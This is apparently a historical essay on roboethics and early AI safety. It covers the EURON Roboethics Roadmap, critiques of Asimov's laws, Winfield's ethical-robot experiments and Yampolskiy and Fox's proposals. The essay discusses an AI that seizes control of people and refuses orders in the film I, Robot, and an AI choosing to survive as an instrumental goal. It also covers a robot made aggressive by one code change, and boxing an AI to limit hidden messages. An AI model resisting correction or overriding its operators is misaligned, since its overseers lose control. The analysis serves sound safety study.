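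The *Roadmap* of the following year treats the two sides unequally. It lists Hall's position as one of four views of what a robot is. The other three are that robots are only machines, that they have an ethical dimension because technology is part of human nature, and that they can be moral agents without having minds. Joy's essay appears only in the bibliography, where it is listed twice. The *Roadmap* mentions Rotblat as the inspiration for a student oath but omits his warning about robots. It repeats the public's question, "Could robots be dangerous for humankind?", but does not answer it.

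The *Roadmap* also turned Hall's conditional argument into a forecast. In the passage that Veruggio quoted in 2005, Hall argued that if people can build machines that exceed them morally as well as intellectually, they have a duty to do so, because such machines would take better care of everything that people value. The *Roadmap* says that humanity "will create" such machines, and that robots with "unshaken morality" will be the new species. The condition matters because people who fear a catastrophe doubt that anyone knows how to make a more intelligent machine morally better as well. Without the condition, a reader can't see where Hall and Joy disagree.

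### Humanoids, industrial robots and home robots

The main part of the *Roadmap* covers eight fields of robotics, from humanoids to toys, and lists benefits, problems and recommendations for each. Three entries overlap most with robot safety and catastrophic AI risk.

| Field | Main problems listed | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | Unpredictable behaviour, dangerous mistakes, takeover by criminals, unemployment, emotional attachment | Operator limits on autonomy, a recorder, serial numbers, protection against misuse, encrypted data |
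| Industrial robots | Loss of jobs, technical dependability | Welfare policies to help workers retrain, education in new skills |
| Home robots | Addiction, safety, privacy, unpredictable behaviour from machine learning, liability for harm | Updated safety standards, privacy law, attention to the mental health of lonely people |

The contributors' account of unpredictability is the most far-sighted part of the document. A useful robot has to learn about its surroundings, the people in them and the effects of its own actions. Its behaviour then depends partly on experience its designers have not seen, so they cannot foresee everything it will do. The contributors noted that none of this requires a science-fiction robot with consciousness or free will. They listed unpredictability again for teams of networked robots and for military robots.

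The EURON Roboethics Roadmap recommends, among other things, that operators should be able to limit a robot's autonomy "when the correct robot behaviour is not guaranteed", and that the robot should carry something like an aircraft's black box to record its behaviour. The limit is meant to prevent harm, while the recorder helps establish afterwards whether the designer, the owner or an intruder was responsible. If a home robot scalds someone, its log could show whether it failed to detect the person or detected them but misjudged the distance.

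The condition for limiting autonomy is hard to apply, though. By the *Roadmap*'s own reasoning, nobody can fully guarantee how a learning robot will behave, so an operator who took the condition literally would always have to limit the robot's autonomy. In practice, operators need to know how much uncertainty is acceptable in a given task. Engineers who follow the factory standards decide this with performance levels and failure rates, but the *Roadmap* has nothing comparable. It sensibly recommends that standards committees set up working groups to study the matter.

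### The missing injuries

The entry on industrial robots lists replacing people in dangerous jobs among the benefits but does not mention injured workers, although robots had been killing people in factories since 1979. A few pages earlier, the contributors wrote that robotics, unlike other sciences, had not yet "had to deal with dramatic situations".

This is partly understandable on a charitable reading. The comparison was with nuclear physics and bioengineering, where events had led the public to demand that scientists stop. The deaths at Flat Rock and Akashi didn't have that effect. Veruggio also described a division of labour in Veruggio and Operto's interview *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics*, some five years after Sanremo. He assigned the technical procedures that make robots safe to a separate school, which he called "Robot-Ethics", and kept roboethics for the wider human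 questions.

This explanation doesn't fully work, because the contributors did list safety as a problem for humanoids and home robots, and they asked for updated safety standards in the home. They left out injuries only in the field with the most experience of them. "Technical dependability" doesn't cover injuries either, because a perfectly dependable robot can still crush a technician who is inside the fence when it restarts.

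The omission left the Roadmap without relevant evidence from factories. The Roadmap was meant to spare roboticists from having to learn ethics "under the pressure of grievous events", and factory engineers had already been through such events. A jury had decided whether a manufacturer was to blame for a death, and accident reports had shown that people approach a robot precisely when it misbehaves, which is likely to be true in a kitchen as well.

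### The missing loss of control

The roadmap contained most of the material for a discussion of superintelligence. It listed a robot that could match and even surpass human intelligence among the most ambitious aims of robotics, and it expected learning to make robots unpredictable. For military research, it recommended closer monitoring of "the potential threats to humankind". Its bibliography includes Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI. *The Quest for Roboethics*, a survey of the field (Capurro 2011), records that Brian Duffy, who had taken part in Sanremo, mentioned the fear of machines causing human extinction in a December 2006 journal issue on robot ethics.

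The *Roadmap* does not describe a machine that resists correction because it is pursuing a goal, the step that would join these pieces. The contributors feared that people would misuse robots. They wrote that humanoids could be used to control human beings long before becoming conscious. Their recommendation that operators limit a robot's autonomy assumes that the robot will not resist, and a recorder is of little use if nobody is left who can act on what it shows.

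The EURON Roboethics Roadmap left out distant questions, and the only reason it gave was that it was premature to consider robot consciousness. This justifies postponing a debate on robot rights but not one on loss of control, because people could lose control of a robot that is not conscious.

In the interview, Veruggio counted robots that rebel against humankind and robots that evolve into superhumans among the legends that burden his field. He attacked what he called the Pinocchio principle, the belief that engineers will eventually produce a human being by copying human functions more and more perfectly. To prevent this confusion, he suggested marking the properties of robots with a star, so that a robot has intelligence*, which may look similar to human intelligence but is a different thing.

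Veruggio has a point about Pinocchio, since a robot can display sadness without feeling it, and it is a mistake to infer the feeling from the shared word. But adding an asterisk to "intelligence" does not remove the danger Joy and Rotblat had in mind. A machine with enough intelligence* to outwit its operators would be dangerous even if it resembled a human being in no other way. Hall's idea of a successor species depends much more on the shared words, because he credits the machines with consciences.

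### Was ten years the right limit?

The best defence of the limit is that ethics has to rest on what engineers know. Veruggio compared roboticists with the eighteenth-century scientists who had to rid electromagnetism of magic. He said that most people knew robots from films, and that roboticists often encouraged the fantasies out of vanity. If a parliament or a standards committee starts from a fantasy, it will write useless rules or obstruct useful research out of fear. A manufacturer can, however, fit a real machine with a recorder or a serial number.

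He also argued on moral grounds that people should secure human rights for everybody on earth before discussing the rights of robots. Governments were already deploying military robots, and he wanted an international debate on whether a machine should ever have a licence to kill. Attention spent on imaginary robots left less for these issues. He believed that economic and political forces steer robotics more than any inner logic of science does, so people who influence those forces now also influence what robots become.

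The best objection to the ten-year limit is that it works only for dangers that people can prepare for within ten years. Suppose a danger is 30 years away and people need 20 years to prepare, so they have to begin in year 10. Contributors who look ten years ahead will first list the danger in year 20, ten years too late, even if they revise their roadmap every year. The limit also fits badly with the precautionary principle that the contributors quoted, which does not require full scientific proof before people act.

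The contributors could have listed preparation for superintelligence as an open issue, even if nobody in 2006 knew how long it would take or what it would consist of. Had they been writing regulations, that uncertainty would have been a strong reason to wait, since an early start might have been wasted effort. But they were drawing up a list of open issues, which can include questions that nobody knows how to answer. They included Hall's successor species, so they could also have included Joy's objection to it.

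The ten-year forecasts were not especially reliable either. The contributors expected people to be living "in a few years" with robots that had self-knowledge and autonomy in the engineering sense. Two decades later, 1X's home robot Neo still needs a remote employee to take over for complicated chores. The ten-year limit did not separate what roboticists could foresee from what they could only imagine as neatly as the contributors hoped. On balance, it worked well for deciding what to recommend but poorly for deciding what to mention. From 2011, advocates of "AI safety engineering" criticized the field much more harshly.

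### From roboethics to responsible robotics

Two projects funded by the European Union continued the work. ETHICBOTS ran from 2005 to 2008 and covered software agents, robots and bionic implants. Its members recommended that when a person and a robot share control, the person should have the highest rank compatible with an analysis of costs and risks. Under that qualification, some robots could be permitted to override people, and the members wanted a systematic ethical evaluation of any such robot. ETICA ran from 2009 to 2011 and covered emerging information technology more generally.

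Some scholars questioned the restriction to human ethics early on. Peter Asaro, whose 2006 paper Capurro summarises, distinguished the ethics built into robots, the ethics of people who design and use them, and the ethics of how people treat them. He argued for addressing all three together, because robots may gain agency gradually, with no clear moment at which their own ethics begins to matter. Capurro's view was closer to Veruggio's. He thought the everyday questions of living with robots were less ambitious in theory than creating moral machines, but more important in practice.

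The most recent successor is *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues, 2025), which came out of a September 2023 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. The participants cite the EURON document as a forerunner and keep its central rule that responsibility belongs to people, not machines. They also share the concern that Cerqui called long-term, warning that designers in rich Western countries may build robots for people whose lives are very different. They admit that most of their group comes from such countries.

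Physical injury is now covered. Araiza-Illan and colleagues expect designers and integrators to follow ISO 12100, the general machinery standard, and ISO 13482, the standard for home robots. They also ask for an independent check of each prototype, including tests under abnormal conditions and a review of the risk assessment.

They also treat unpredictability more exactly than the 2006 roadmap did. They compare two systems that tell a vehicle where it is. One works 99 per cent of the time but never detects its own failures, so the vehicle relies on a wrong position 1 per cent of the time. The other works only 90 per cent of the time but detects 99 per cent of its failures, so the vehicle relies on a wrong position just 0.1 per cent of the time (10 per cent × 1 per cent). The less accurate system is ten times better by this measure, provided the vehicle can do something safe when a failure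 is detected. This partly answers the question that the contributors in Genoa left open, because an operator, or the robot itself, can limit autonomy when the system reports that its position may be wrong.

The section on safety now lists loss of control and value misalignment among the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning highly autonomous systems with some cognitive abilities that match or exceed those of people. Araiza-Illan and colleagues distinguish these concerns from the physical and operational safety that roboticists have traditionally dealt with, but see both as aiming for machines that behave predictably and in line with human values. They do not take the subject much further, and none of the 28 gaps and questions they set out for future work is about keeping control of a system more capable than its operators. The gaps they consider more urgent include the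 teaching of responsible robotics, the reporting of irresponsible practices and a market for second-hand robots.

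## Asimov's laws as read by roboticists and by the Singularity Institute

The EURON roadmap left open whether Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics could ever become an ethics for robots. In the same decade, several roboticists and the Singularity Institute said they could not, for different reasons.

Asimov, an American science fiction writer, first stated the three laws together in "Runaround", a story in the March 1942 issue of the magazine *Astounding*. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics* gives the full wording, which comes to this:

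1. A robot may not injure a person, or let a person come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey people's orders, unless obeying would break the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless doing so would break the First or Second Law.

Asimov used the laws to create problems for his characters. The Conversation's *Asimov's laws of robotics aren't the moral guidelines they appear to be* retells the plot of "Runaround", in which a robot nicknamed Speedy has orders to fetch selenium on Mercury, but a toxic gas near the selenium could destroy the robot. Speedy approaches to follow the order, retreats from the danger, and ends up going in circles. One of the human characters finally puts himself in danger, and Speedy rescues him because the First Law outranks the other two.

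Asimov saw the laws as more than a plot device. In a passage that Aberystwyth University reproduces, he pointed out that knives have hilts and stairs have banisters, and asked readers to think of a robot as "simply another artifact". Factory engineers think in much the same way when they remove a hazard from a machine's design. In 1985 Asimov added a "Zeroth Law", which protects humanity as a whole and takes precedence over the others.

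*The Laws Of Robotics* (Bartneck, 2021) describes how journalists and policymakers often respond to talk of machine ethics by saying that Asimov already solved the problem with his laws. Some researchers have also used the laws. The computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni tried to make the First Law precise for software in 1994, and *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) includes Asimov's laws among its written rules for robots.

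### The "3 Laws Unsafe" campaign

On 15 July 2004, the day before the film *I, Robot* opened, the Singularity Institute announced a website called "3 Laws Unsafe". In *Singularity Institute Announces "3 Laws Unsafe" Campaign* (Emerson, 2004), the Institute's executive director, Tyler Emerson, promised articles by several authors, a weekly poll, a blog and a reading list. He called the film's constraints "extremely dangerous and excessively lacking as an approach to moral AI". His colleague Michael Anissimov credited Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy with informing the public about the issue.

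The announcement contained little argument, but the film's plot shows what the Institute was worried about. A central computer that controls the robots notices that people harm one another through war and pollution. Without malfunctioning or turning malicious, it takes control of people for their own protection, because the First Law forbids it to stand by. When they order it to stop, it refuses, because the Second Law doesn't require it to obey an order that would let people come to harm.

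The computer breaks the First Law if "harm" includes the loss of freedom, but once the computer is in control, its interpretation of the word is the one that counts. Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin made a similar point in a lecture slide titled *Asimov's Laws in 1942*. He wrote that human laws are ambiguous and need judges, and that nobody should want "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes".

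Within two days of the launch, people were debating the campaign on an internet forum. In the thread *Are Asimov's three laws of robotics safe?* (2004), an anonymous supporter agreed with another poster that trying to control something smarter than its makers is futile. The supporter wanted designers to build an AI that is good of its own accord and can work out the spirit of a rule as well as its letter. The argument applied to any number of unchangeable moral rules. The supporter also said that surviving helps with almost any goal, so an AI might choose to survive even without a survival instinct. Eight years later, Bostrom published his instrumental convergence thesis, which includes this idea.

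Eliezer Yudkowsky had already described an alternative for the Institute in the section on "Unity of Will" in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. The AI would share its makers' aim of treating people well, so it would welcome their corrections and have no reason to evade them. Critics often called Asimov's laws adversarial because the laws assume a machine that would misbehave if it could.

The Institute's case against the laws was stronger than its case for the alternative. Emerson promised "a mind that is humane in nature", a goal that leaves the method open. When a forum member asked how people could keep such an AI nice after teaching it to be, the campaign's supporter offered no method. The supporter also conceded that few real AI projects proposed to use the laws. The campaign was therefore aimed mostly at popular opinion.

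### McCauley's emails to roboticists

Around 2006 Lee McCauley, a robotics researcher at the University of Memphis, sent "a handful of e-mails" to specialists he had met or whose papers he knew, asking whether anyone could build Asimov's laws into future robots. The Memphis paper *The 3 Laws of Robotics* reproduces five replies. They show how some well-informed people argued, but this was not a survey, so they can't show what roboticists in general believed.

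James Kuffner of Carnegie Mellon University objected to the wording of Asimov's laws. Computers deal with logical and numerical problems, he wrote, so a programmer would first have to turn "come to harm" into one of those. Doug Blank of Bryn Mawr College pointed out that most robots could not recognize that they were looking at a person, and this was the easiest concept the laws required. A robot would also need to understand harm, intentions and itself, and then work out what an action would cause and whether that would break a law.

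David Bourne, also at Carnegie Mellon, thought a robot should look for people before it swings its arm, although it may miss someone. Looking is also an action with possible consequences, so a robot that had to be certain would never finish checking. Factory engineers avoid this problem by accepting a low enough rate of dangerous failures. Bourne also thought the Third Law was poor. Asimov's robots put orders before their own safety, but most real robots refuse a command to move faster or push harder than their design allows, and Bourne thought they should.

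Maja Mataric of the University of Southern California wrote that every roboticist knew the laws but no robotics textbook included them. In practice, the software that keeps a robot safe is spread through the whole system and doesn't divide neatly into ranked rules. She added that the general aim behind the laws was still a priority for any robot that deals with people.

Blank also argued that a robot clever enough to understand the laws would probably not run on easily understood rules. Its behaviour would emerge from many lower-level systems, and it would follow spoken rules about as well as people do. Nobody could wire the laws in either, because nobody would know the system's internal language. He compared wiring them in to using brain surgery to stop people from breaking the law. His argument has held up well, and of all the points in the four roboticists' replies, it comes closest to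 the Institute's concern.

Aaron Sloman, a professor of AI and cognitive science at the University of Birmingham, doubted that anyone *should* implement the laws. He saw no reason to hold a robot to different ethical rules from a person if it was as intelligent as a person and had friends and dependents, and he called the laws a form of "racialism or speciesism". He also thought "harm" was too vague. A parent who forcibly stops a child from doing something dangerous is behaving well, but people might call the same act harm if a stranger did it. The laws also do not settle what to do when protecting one person harms another.

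Only Sloman addressed the public's fear of robots, which McCauley had mentioned in his email. He replied that humans were among the things on earth most to be feared, and that more intelligent machines would be less likely to act from greed, nationalism or sadism because they would have "far better goals to pursue". He compared the designers of robots that are not human-like with the designers of nuclear power plants and giant dams. He expected most threats from robots in the foreseeable future to be tiny by comparison, partly because progress in AI was so hard.

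Sloman's confidence in intelligent machines conflicts with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that greater intelligence doesn't necessarily bring better goals. Sloman's remark about slow progress was fair for the robots of 2006, but it applies less as AI improves. McCauley asked the other four only whether the laws were practical, so we cannot count them as dismissing catastrophic risk.

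### Why the two rejections differ

Blank, Kuffner and Bourne were mostly thinking of a robot that understands too little to follow the laws, while the Institute was thinking of one that understands them better than its makers do. Progress in AI therefore weakens the roboticists' case against the laws but strengthens the Institute's. If engineers worked through Blank's list and built a robot that recognises people, knows what harms them and predicts the results of its actions, most of the practical objections would disappear. The Institute's objection would then begin to apply, because the robot could find ways of preventing harm that its makers never considered and would not want.

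The vagueness of "harm" troubled both groups. Kuffner worried that programmers could not write the law down, while the campaign's supporters worried that programmers would write something down and the machine would act on an interpretation nobody intended. Kuffner's problem is safer, because a programmer who cannot write the law knows that the work is unfinished.

There are few records of contact between the two groups. *AI Armageddon and the Three Laws of Robotics* (McCauley, 2007) cites an article from the campaign's website, "Robot Oppression: Unethicality of the Three Laws". The article's title suggests that it shares Sloman's complaint that the laws are unfair to robots, which is quite different from the Institute's main worry. McCauley thought the public's fear of intelligent robots was unfounded.

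### Duties for people instead of laws for robots

Robin Murphy, who works on rescue robots at Texas A&M University, wrote of Asimov's laws in 2009: "It was a literary device. Let it go!" Her post, *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* (2009), appeared on the website of her research centre, CRASAR. In it she recalled a researcher who told the press that a robot met the First Law because it avoided people. The robot was actually avoiding sources of heat, and it avoided people because they are warm.

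Murphy and David Woods, an Ohio State University researcher who studies how people work with automation, published a set of replacement laws that year. They mentioned "3 Laws Unsafe" in one sentence, describing it as an attempt to counter what the public expected of robots after *I, Robot*, but did not discuss the argument about minds more capable than their makers.

Some of their objections resemble those in McCauley's emails, for instance that robots cannot reliably recognise people or follow open-ended conversation. They also noted that armed military robots had already made the First Law out of date. But their main objection was that Asimov made the robot responsible for safety. Legally a robot is a product. After an accident, people look for whoever set it up badly, gave it the wrong instructions or failed to stop it. Murphy and Woods therefore proposed three other laws:

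1. People may not deploy a robot unless they and the robot, working together, meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
2. A robot must respond to people in a way that suits their roles.
3. A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it can hand over control smoothly and keeps to the other two laws.

Under the replacement for the First Law, for example, a team fails in its duty if it sends out a robot without deciding what the robot should do when it loses radio contact. Robots are known to lose contact, so this holds even if nobody could have predicted when the signal would drop. Asimov's Second Law required robots to obey any human being, but under its replacement a robot might ignore a hacker completely and ask someone who exceeds their authority to have a superior confirm the order.

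The law on handing over control allows the machine to overrule people in some situations. Murphy and Woods gave the example of aircraft software that keeps a plane within safe limits even if the pilot commands otherwise, because some dangers develop too fast for a person to respond. They expected designers to identify such situations in advance. This is sensible for an aircraft because engineers can calculate and test its limits. It would be much riskier to let a highly capable system judge for itself when people should not have control.

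Murphy had insisted on exactly three laws to mirror Asimov's, but she agreed with Woods that anyone who really wanted laws would do better to start over. A group in Britain did so the following year. Two research councils, one for engineering and physical science and one for the arts and humanities, invited a couple of dozen experts to consider how robots should fit into British society. The group wrote five principles of robotics:

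- Robots are tools with many uses, and nobody should design them solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except in the interests of national security.
- People are the responsible agents, and they should design and operate robots to comply with the law, including the right to privacy.
- Robots are products, and their makers should ensure that they are safe and secure.
- Designers should not use a robot's appearance to deceive vulnerable users, who should be able to tell that it is a machine.
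- It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

These principles leave no moral decisions to the robot. Like Veruggio, the group addressed designers and users. Under the principles, a court can determine whom to hold responsible, and a manufacturer has reason to take care. They do not cover a machine that its responsible owner can no longer control.

Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, was one of the group. In *Robot ethics and bad workmen*, an editorial in the journal *Industrial Robot*, Loughlin (2011) agreed with him that Asimov's laws would be impossible to implement for the foreseeable future. Loughlin found Winfield's hopes for ethical roboticists laudable but "perhaps a tad optimistic".

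### A robot with an Asimov-like rule

Three years later, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) built a small wheeled robot that followed part of the First Law in a very simple setting. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, they called it the A-robot, after Asimov. It had a "consequence engine", a simulation of itself and its surroundings that it used to try out actions before taking them.

Suppose the robot and a person are both heading for a hole. The engine simulates each action open to the robot and scores the danger from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal. A low-speed collision scores 4.

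| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action least dangerous for the person. In this example it turns right and risks a collision, because the person falls into the hole if it does anything else. The rule covers both halves of the First Law, since the robot normally avoids bumping into people but will bump into one to prevent something worse.

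The real robot repeated the process every half second, looking ten seconds ahead. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so each half second allowed 300 seconds of simulation, enough to test 30 actions. A second robot, the H-robot, stood in for the person. It could not detect the hole, a virtual square 60 cm across, but it steered away from obstacles, so the A-robot could save it by getting in its way.

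The A-robot avoided the hole every time when it was alone in the arena. When Winfield and colleagues added one H-robot, the A-robot always saved it. They then sent two H-robots towards the hole at about the same time and ran the trial 33 times. Winfield (2014) gives the counts in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, a blog post with the same title as the paper. The A-robot saved one H-robot in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14, although it had time to save at least one. It would start towards one H-robot, detect the other, turn towards that one and arrive too late for either.

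Gizmodo quoted a report that the robot had wasted its time "fretting over its decision". Winfield himself had written that it changed its mind, and later admitted to a reader that this was too anthropomorphic. The robot recalculated every half second, with no memory of the rescue it had begun. This helped when there was one H-robot, because each new calculation corrected errors in the last prediction, but when two were in nearly equal danger, a slight movement could reverse the result. The successful rescues depended on chance, such as small differences in when the H-robots set off.

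Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a rule for choosing between the two because they thought ethicists should decide it. They were right about rules that rank people by age or importance. But a robot could also pick one person at random and carry on until that rescue was over, which would favour nobody and probably save someone in most runs. One of Winfield's readers pointed out that in Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn*, a robot faced with two equal harms chooses at random and then sticks to its choice.

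The experiment doesn't answer the objections that Blank and Kuffner raised, because the researchers solved those problems for the robot in advance. Overhead cameras tracked reflective markers on each robot, so the A-robot never had to recognise a person. The researchers defined harm as entering a marked square and gave the A-robot the square's position. They claimed only that the robot was "minimally ethical".

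The trials are also poor evidence about superintelligence, and Winfield, who was sceptical of warnings on that subject, did not claim otherwise. The A-robot failed because it was too slow and kept no memory of its choice, so a more capable robot would have done better. The Institute feared a failure that gets worse as the machine becomes more capable. The trials do illustrate that a rule that works every time in the situation its designers had in mind can fail in 42 per cent of runs when they add one more robot.

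### What a proof could cover

Testing can miss such cases, so Winfield also worked with two computer scientists on formal verification. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the scenario as a program on a five-by-five grid, with the hole in the middle and two simulated people. At each step, each person had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole. A program called a model checker then went through every possible run.

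Dennis and colleagues proved that the robot always reached its destination. They could not prove that nobody fell into the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person who needed help. They did prove the narrower claim that a person never falls in if the robot believes that the person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them. This proof depends on what the robot believes, so it would still be valid if a real robot's camera failed to detect someone and that person fell.

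### Turning the ethical robot into a harmful one

Winfield continued the work with Dieter Vanderelst, also in Bristol, and they moved to humanoid robots. In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017), they added spoken orders so that a robot could follow simple versions of all three laws. They used Asimov's laws as a convenient test and gave them no special status.

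They had also begun to ask whether someone could misuse such a robot. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, set up a game with two positions on the floor that served as buttons, one right and one wrong. A red robot played a person who did not know which button was right, and a blue robot knew. The blue robot could do nothing, go to either button, or point to either one. It assumed the person would follow its advice.

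For each of these five actions, the blue robot predicted where both players would end up. It then gave each player a score q that depended on the player's final distance d, in metres, from the wrong button:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

A player standing on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and a player a metre or more away scores almost 1. The ethical robot picks the action with the highest score for the person. If the person is walking towards the wrong button, doing nothing scores about 0.08 and pointing to the right button scores almost 1, so the robot waves its arms and points.

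Vanderelst and Winfield then changed the one line of code that determines whose score counts. When the robot used its own score instead of the person's, it went to the right button itself and ignored the person. When it used the negative of the person's score, it became aggressive. If the person was walking towards the right button, doing nothing was worth almost −1 and pointing to the wrong button was worth −0.08, so the robot sent the person the wrong way. If the person was already walking towards the wrong button, the robot did nothing.

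All three versions made the same predictions, so the aggressive robot had as much information about what was good for the person as the ethical one. This is a small counterexample to the idea, which Sloman had relied on, that better understanding by itself brings better goals. But the robot's designers kept prediction and evaluation in separate parts of the program, so the result can't settle whether an AI that learns its goals, or can reflect on them, would be as easy to switch from ethical to aggressive. Winfield, in *Could we make a moral machine*, was surprised to find that a robot doesn't need to be sentient to be ethical, and evidently it doesn't need to be sentient to be aggressive either.

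Vanderelst and Winfield considered a technical remedy in which each robot must check its ethical rules with a secure server and shut down if the check fails. They doubted that this would stop a determined designer or hacker, and concluded that preventing misuse requires regulation and legislation. They argued that without these, work on ethical robots would increase the risk of malpractice. This claim goes further than their experiment supports. Companies want robots that can predict what people will do for many ordinary commercial reasons, so a swindler could probably get the necessary technology even if nobody worked on robot ethics.

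The Bristol researchers worried about unscrupulous people, while the Singularity Institute worried about a machine whose makers meant well. The same line of code is relevant to both concerns, since a programmer could also type the minus sign by mistake. In the Bristol arena, the researchers would have seen the robot pointing the wrong way and corrected the line before the next trial, but the operators of a system more capable than they are might not get the chance.

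## A call for AI safety engineering and an interview with a verification researcher, 2011–2014

In October 2011 Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, told a conference in Thessaloniki that machine ethics researchers were taking the wrong approach. In *Artificial intelligence safety engineering* (Yampolskiy, 2011) he called attempts to let machines make ethical decisions "misguided" and proposed a science of safety engineering instead. He expanded the argument with Joshua Fox, a research associate of the Singularity Institute, in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yampolskiy and Fox, 2013).

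### The charge against machine ethics and roboethics

Yampolskiy and Fox wrote that the rapid growth of research on the ethics and safety of intelligent machines "has not brought real progress". They thought most papers did little more than argue about which human school of ethics, such as Kantianism or utilitarianism, to install in a machine. Machine ethicists also discussed machines of roughly human intelligence or below, but Yampolskiy and Fox expected a human-level machine to improve itself and soon surpass that level.

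The economist Robin Hanson had argued that people should mostly want robots to be law-abiding, since robots that used law to keep the peace among themselves would also respect human property. Yampolskiy and Fox replied that people obey the law partly because they fear punishment and need one another. An AI more powerful than the state would lack these reasons to behave well, because it could resist punishment and would need nothing that people could offer. They also argued that passing a test on moral questions would not show that a machine will behave morally, since it could predict what people consider right without acting accordingly.

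The complaint about moral theories fairly describes part of machine ethics, but Yampolskiy and Fox were closer to that field than they suggested. They wanted AI systems with "human-friendly values", and giving a machine values is one way of building morality into it, but they rejected a machine that deliberates about right and wrong and reaches uncertain answers.

The complaint does not fit roboethics. Yampolskiy and Fox cited a 2010 article by Veruggio in a long list of approaches that also included machine ethics, robot rights and even Yudkowsky's "Friendly AI", which they favoured. But Veruggio was concerned with the duties of designers and users, so he had no need to choose a moral theory for the robot. The complaint about the level of intelligence is fairer, since the EURON roadmap covered only the next ten years.

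Yampolskiy and Fox also made a proposal that belongs to roboethics by Veruggio's definition, because it places a duty on researchers and does not depend on a machine's moral judgments. They wanted review boards, like those for medical experiments, to judge whether a research project might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). A board could then supervise the project, limit its funding or ban it.

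### Safety proofs for a machine that redesigns itself

Yampolskiy and Fox said the new field's "grand challenge" was to develop a safety mechanism that would still work after thousands of generations of self-improvement without human help. They thought a superintelligent machine could probably get round any rule, so it had to have safe goals from the start. Ideally, each generation would also give outside examiners a proof that it and its next upgrade were safe.

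They admitted that this might be impossible. One obstacle is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Suppose an AI approves a successor only if it can prove the successor will act safely, and the successor takes an action only after proving that action safe. The first AI must then show that anything its successor proves is true. If both use the same axioms, the first AI has to prove that its own reasoning is sound. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent system capable of ordinary arithmetic can't do this in general. The AI could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

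Yampolskiy and Fox also worried that a single bug, or a later hardware fault that changed the program, would void the guarantee. As a stopgap, they described keeping the AI in a sealed computer and asking it only "safe questions". A scientist with two possible cancer cures, each needing three years of work, might ask which to try first. The AI could answer with a single bit, which leaves little room for a hidden message. If the answer was wrong, the scientist would lose three years but could still develop the other cure.

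Despite its name, Yampolskiy and Fox's AI safety engineering took little from existing robot safety engineering. Their bibliography contains no robot safety standard and omits Nancy Leveson, who had published a well-known survey of software safety in 1986. They borrowed instead from computer security, medical ethics and the rules geneticists had adopted for recombinant DNA experiments.

Factory safety had ideas that AI safety researchers could use. Factory engineers repeat the risk assessment after every change, which for a machine that rewrites itself would mean repeating it constantly. They also prefer removing a hazard to fencing it off, much as Yampolskiy and Fox preferred safe goals to rules. The two groups differed over how much risk to accept. A performance level permits a certain rate of dangerous failures, while Yampolskiy and Fox wanted something close to mathematical certainty.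 That makes sense if one failure could be permanent, but no engineer of physical machines has met that standard.

Safety engineers later made the connection themselves. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) applied lessons from aircraft flight control and other critical systems to AI companies' safety frameworks. It was presented at a conference organised by the UK's AI Safety Institute in November 2024.

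### Tacchella's doubt that anyone would release an unsafe robot

The Singularity Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, interviewed several engineers who worked on robots or formal verification, including Armando Tacchella of the University of Genoa, in the city where the roboethics workshop had met in 2006. According to *Armando Tacchella on Safety in Future AI Systems*, Tacchella had written before the interview that he was "quite skeptical" that strongly autonomous robots would appear before somebody had shown convincingly that they were harmless.

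Muehlhauser asked whether companies and governments would wait, given the money and military advantage at stake. Tacchella replied that engineers knew this pressure well, and he didn't rule out accidents. He expected makers of weakly autonomous robots, or of robots unlikely to cause serious harm, to accept some incidents because preventing all of them would cost too much. He thought strong autonomy combined with the potential for serious harm would deter makers from simply extending their usual methods.

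His example was a shipping company that buys a fleet of Google's driverless cars to deliver parcels. He thought this was already technically feasible but did not expect it soon. People might not want a machine to decide whether to run down a pedestrian. Nobody could yet ensure that the car would behave safely without an operator ready to press an emergency stop, and even if somebody could, it might cost too much. It was also unclear whether the carmaker, the AI supplier or the operator would be liable for a crash.

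Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has since put driverless cars on public roads. It took years, as Tacchella expected, but the case for the cars' safety relies heavily on test driving, simulation and crash records rather than a proof covering the whole car. His argument is most convincing for this kind of product, where an accident is visible and a court can make someone pay for it, and weaker for a system that behaves well in every test and causes harm only later. He also did not address the military incentive.

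Sandor Veres, a control engineer in Sheffield whom Muehlhauser also interviewed, was less confident. He said in *Sandor Veres on autonomous agents* that research on robots' capabilities was likely to outpace research on their safety. But he thought greater capability would itself reduce mistakes, provided engineers could formally verify how the robot made its decisions.

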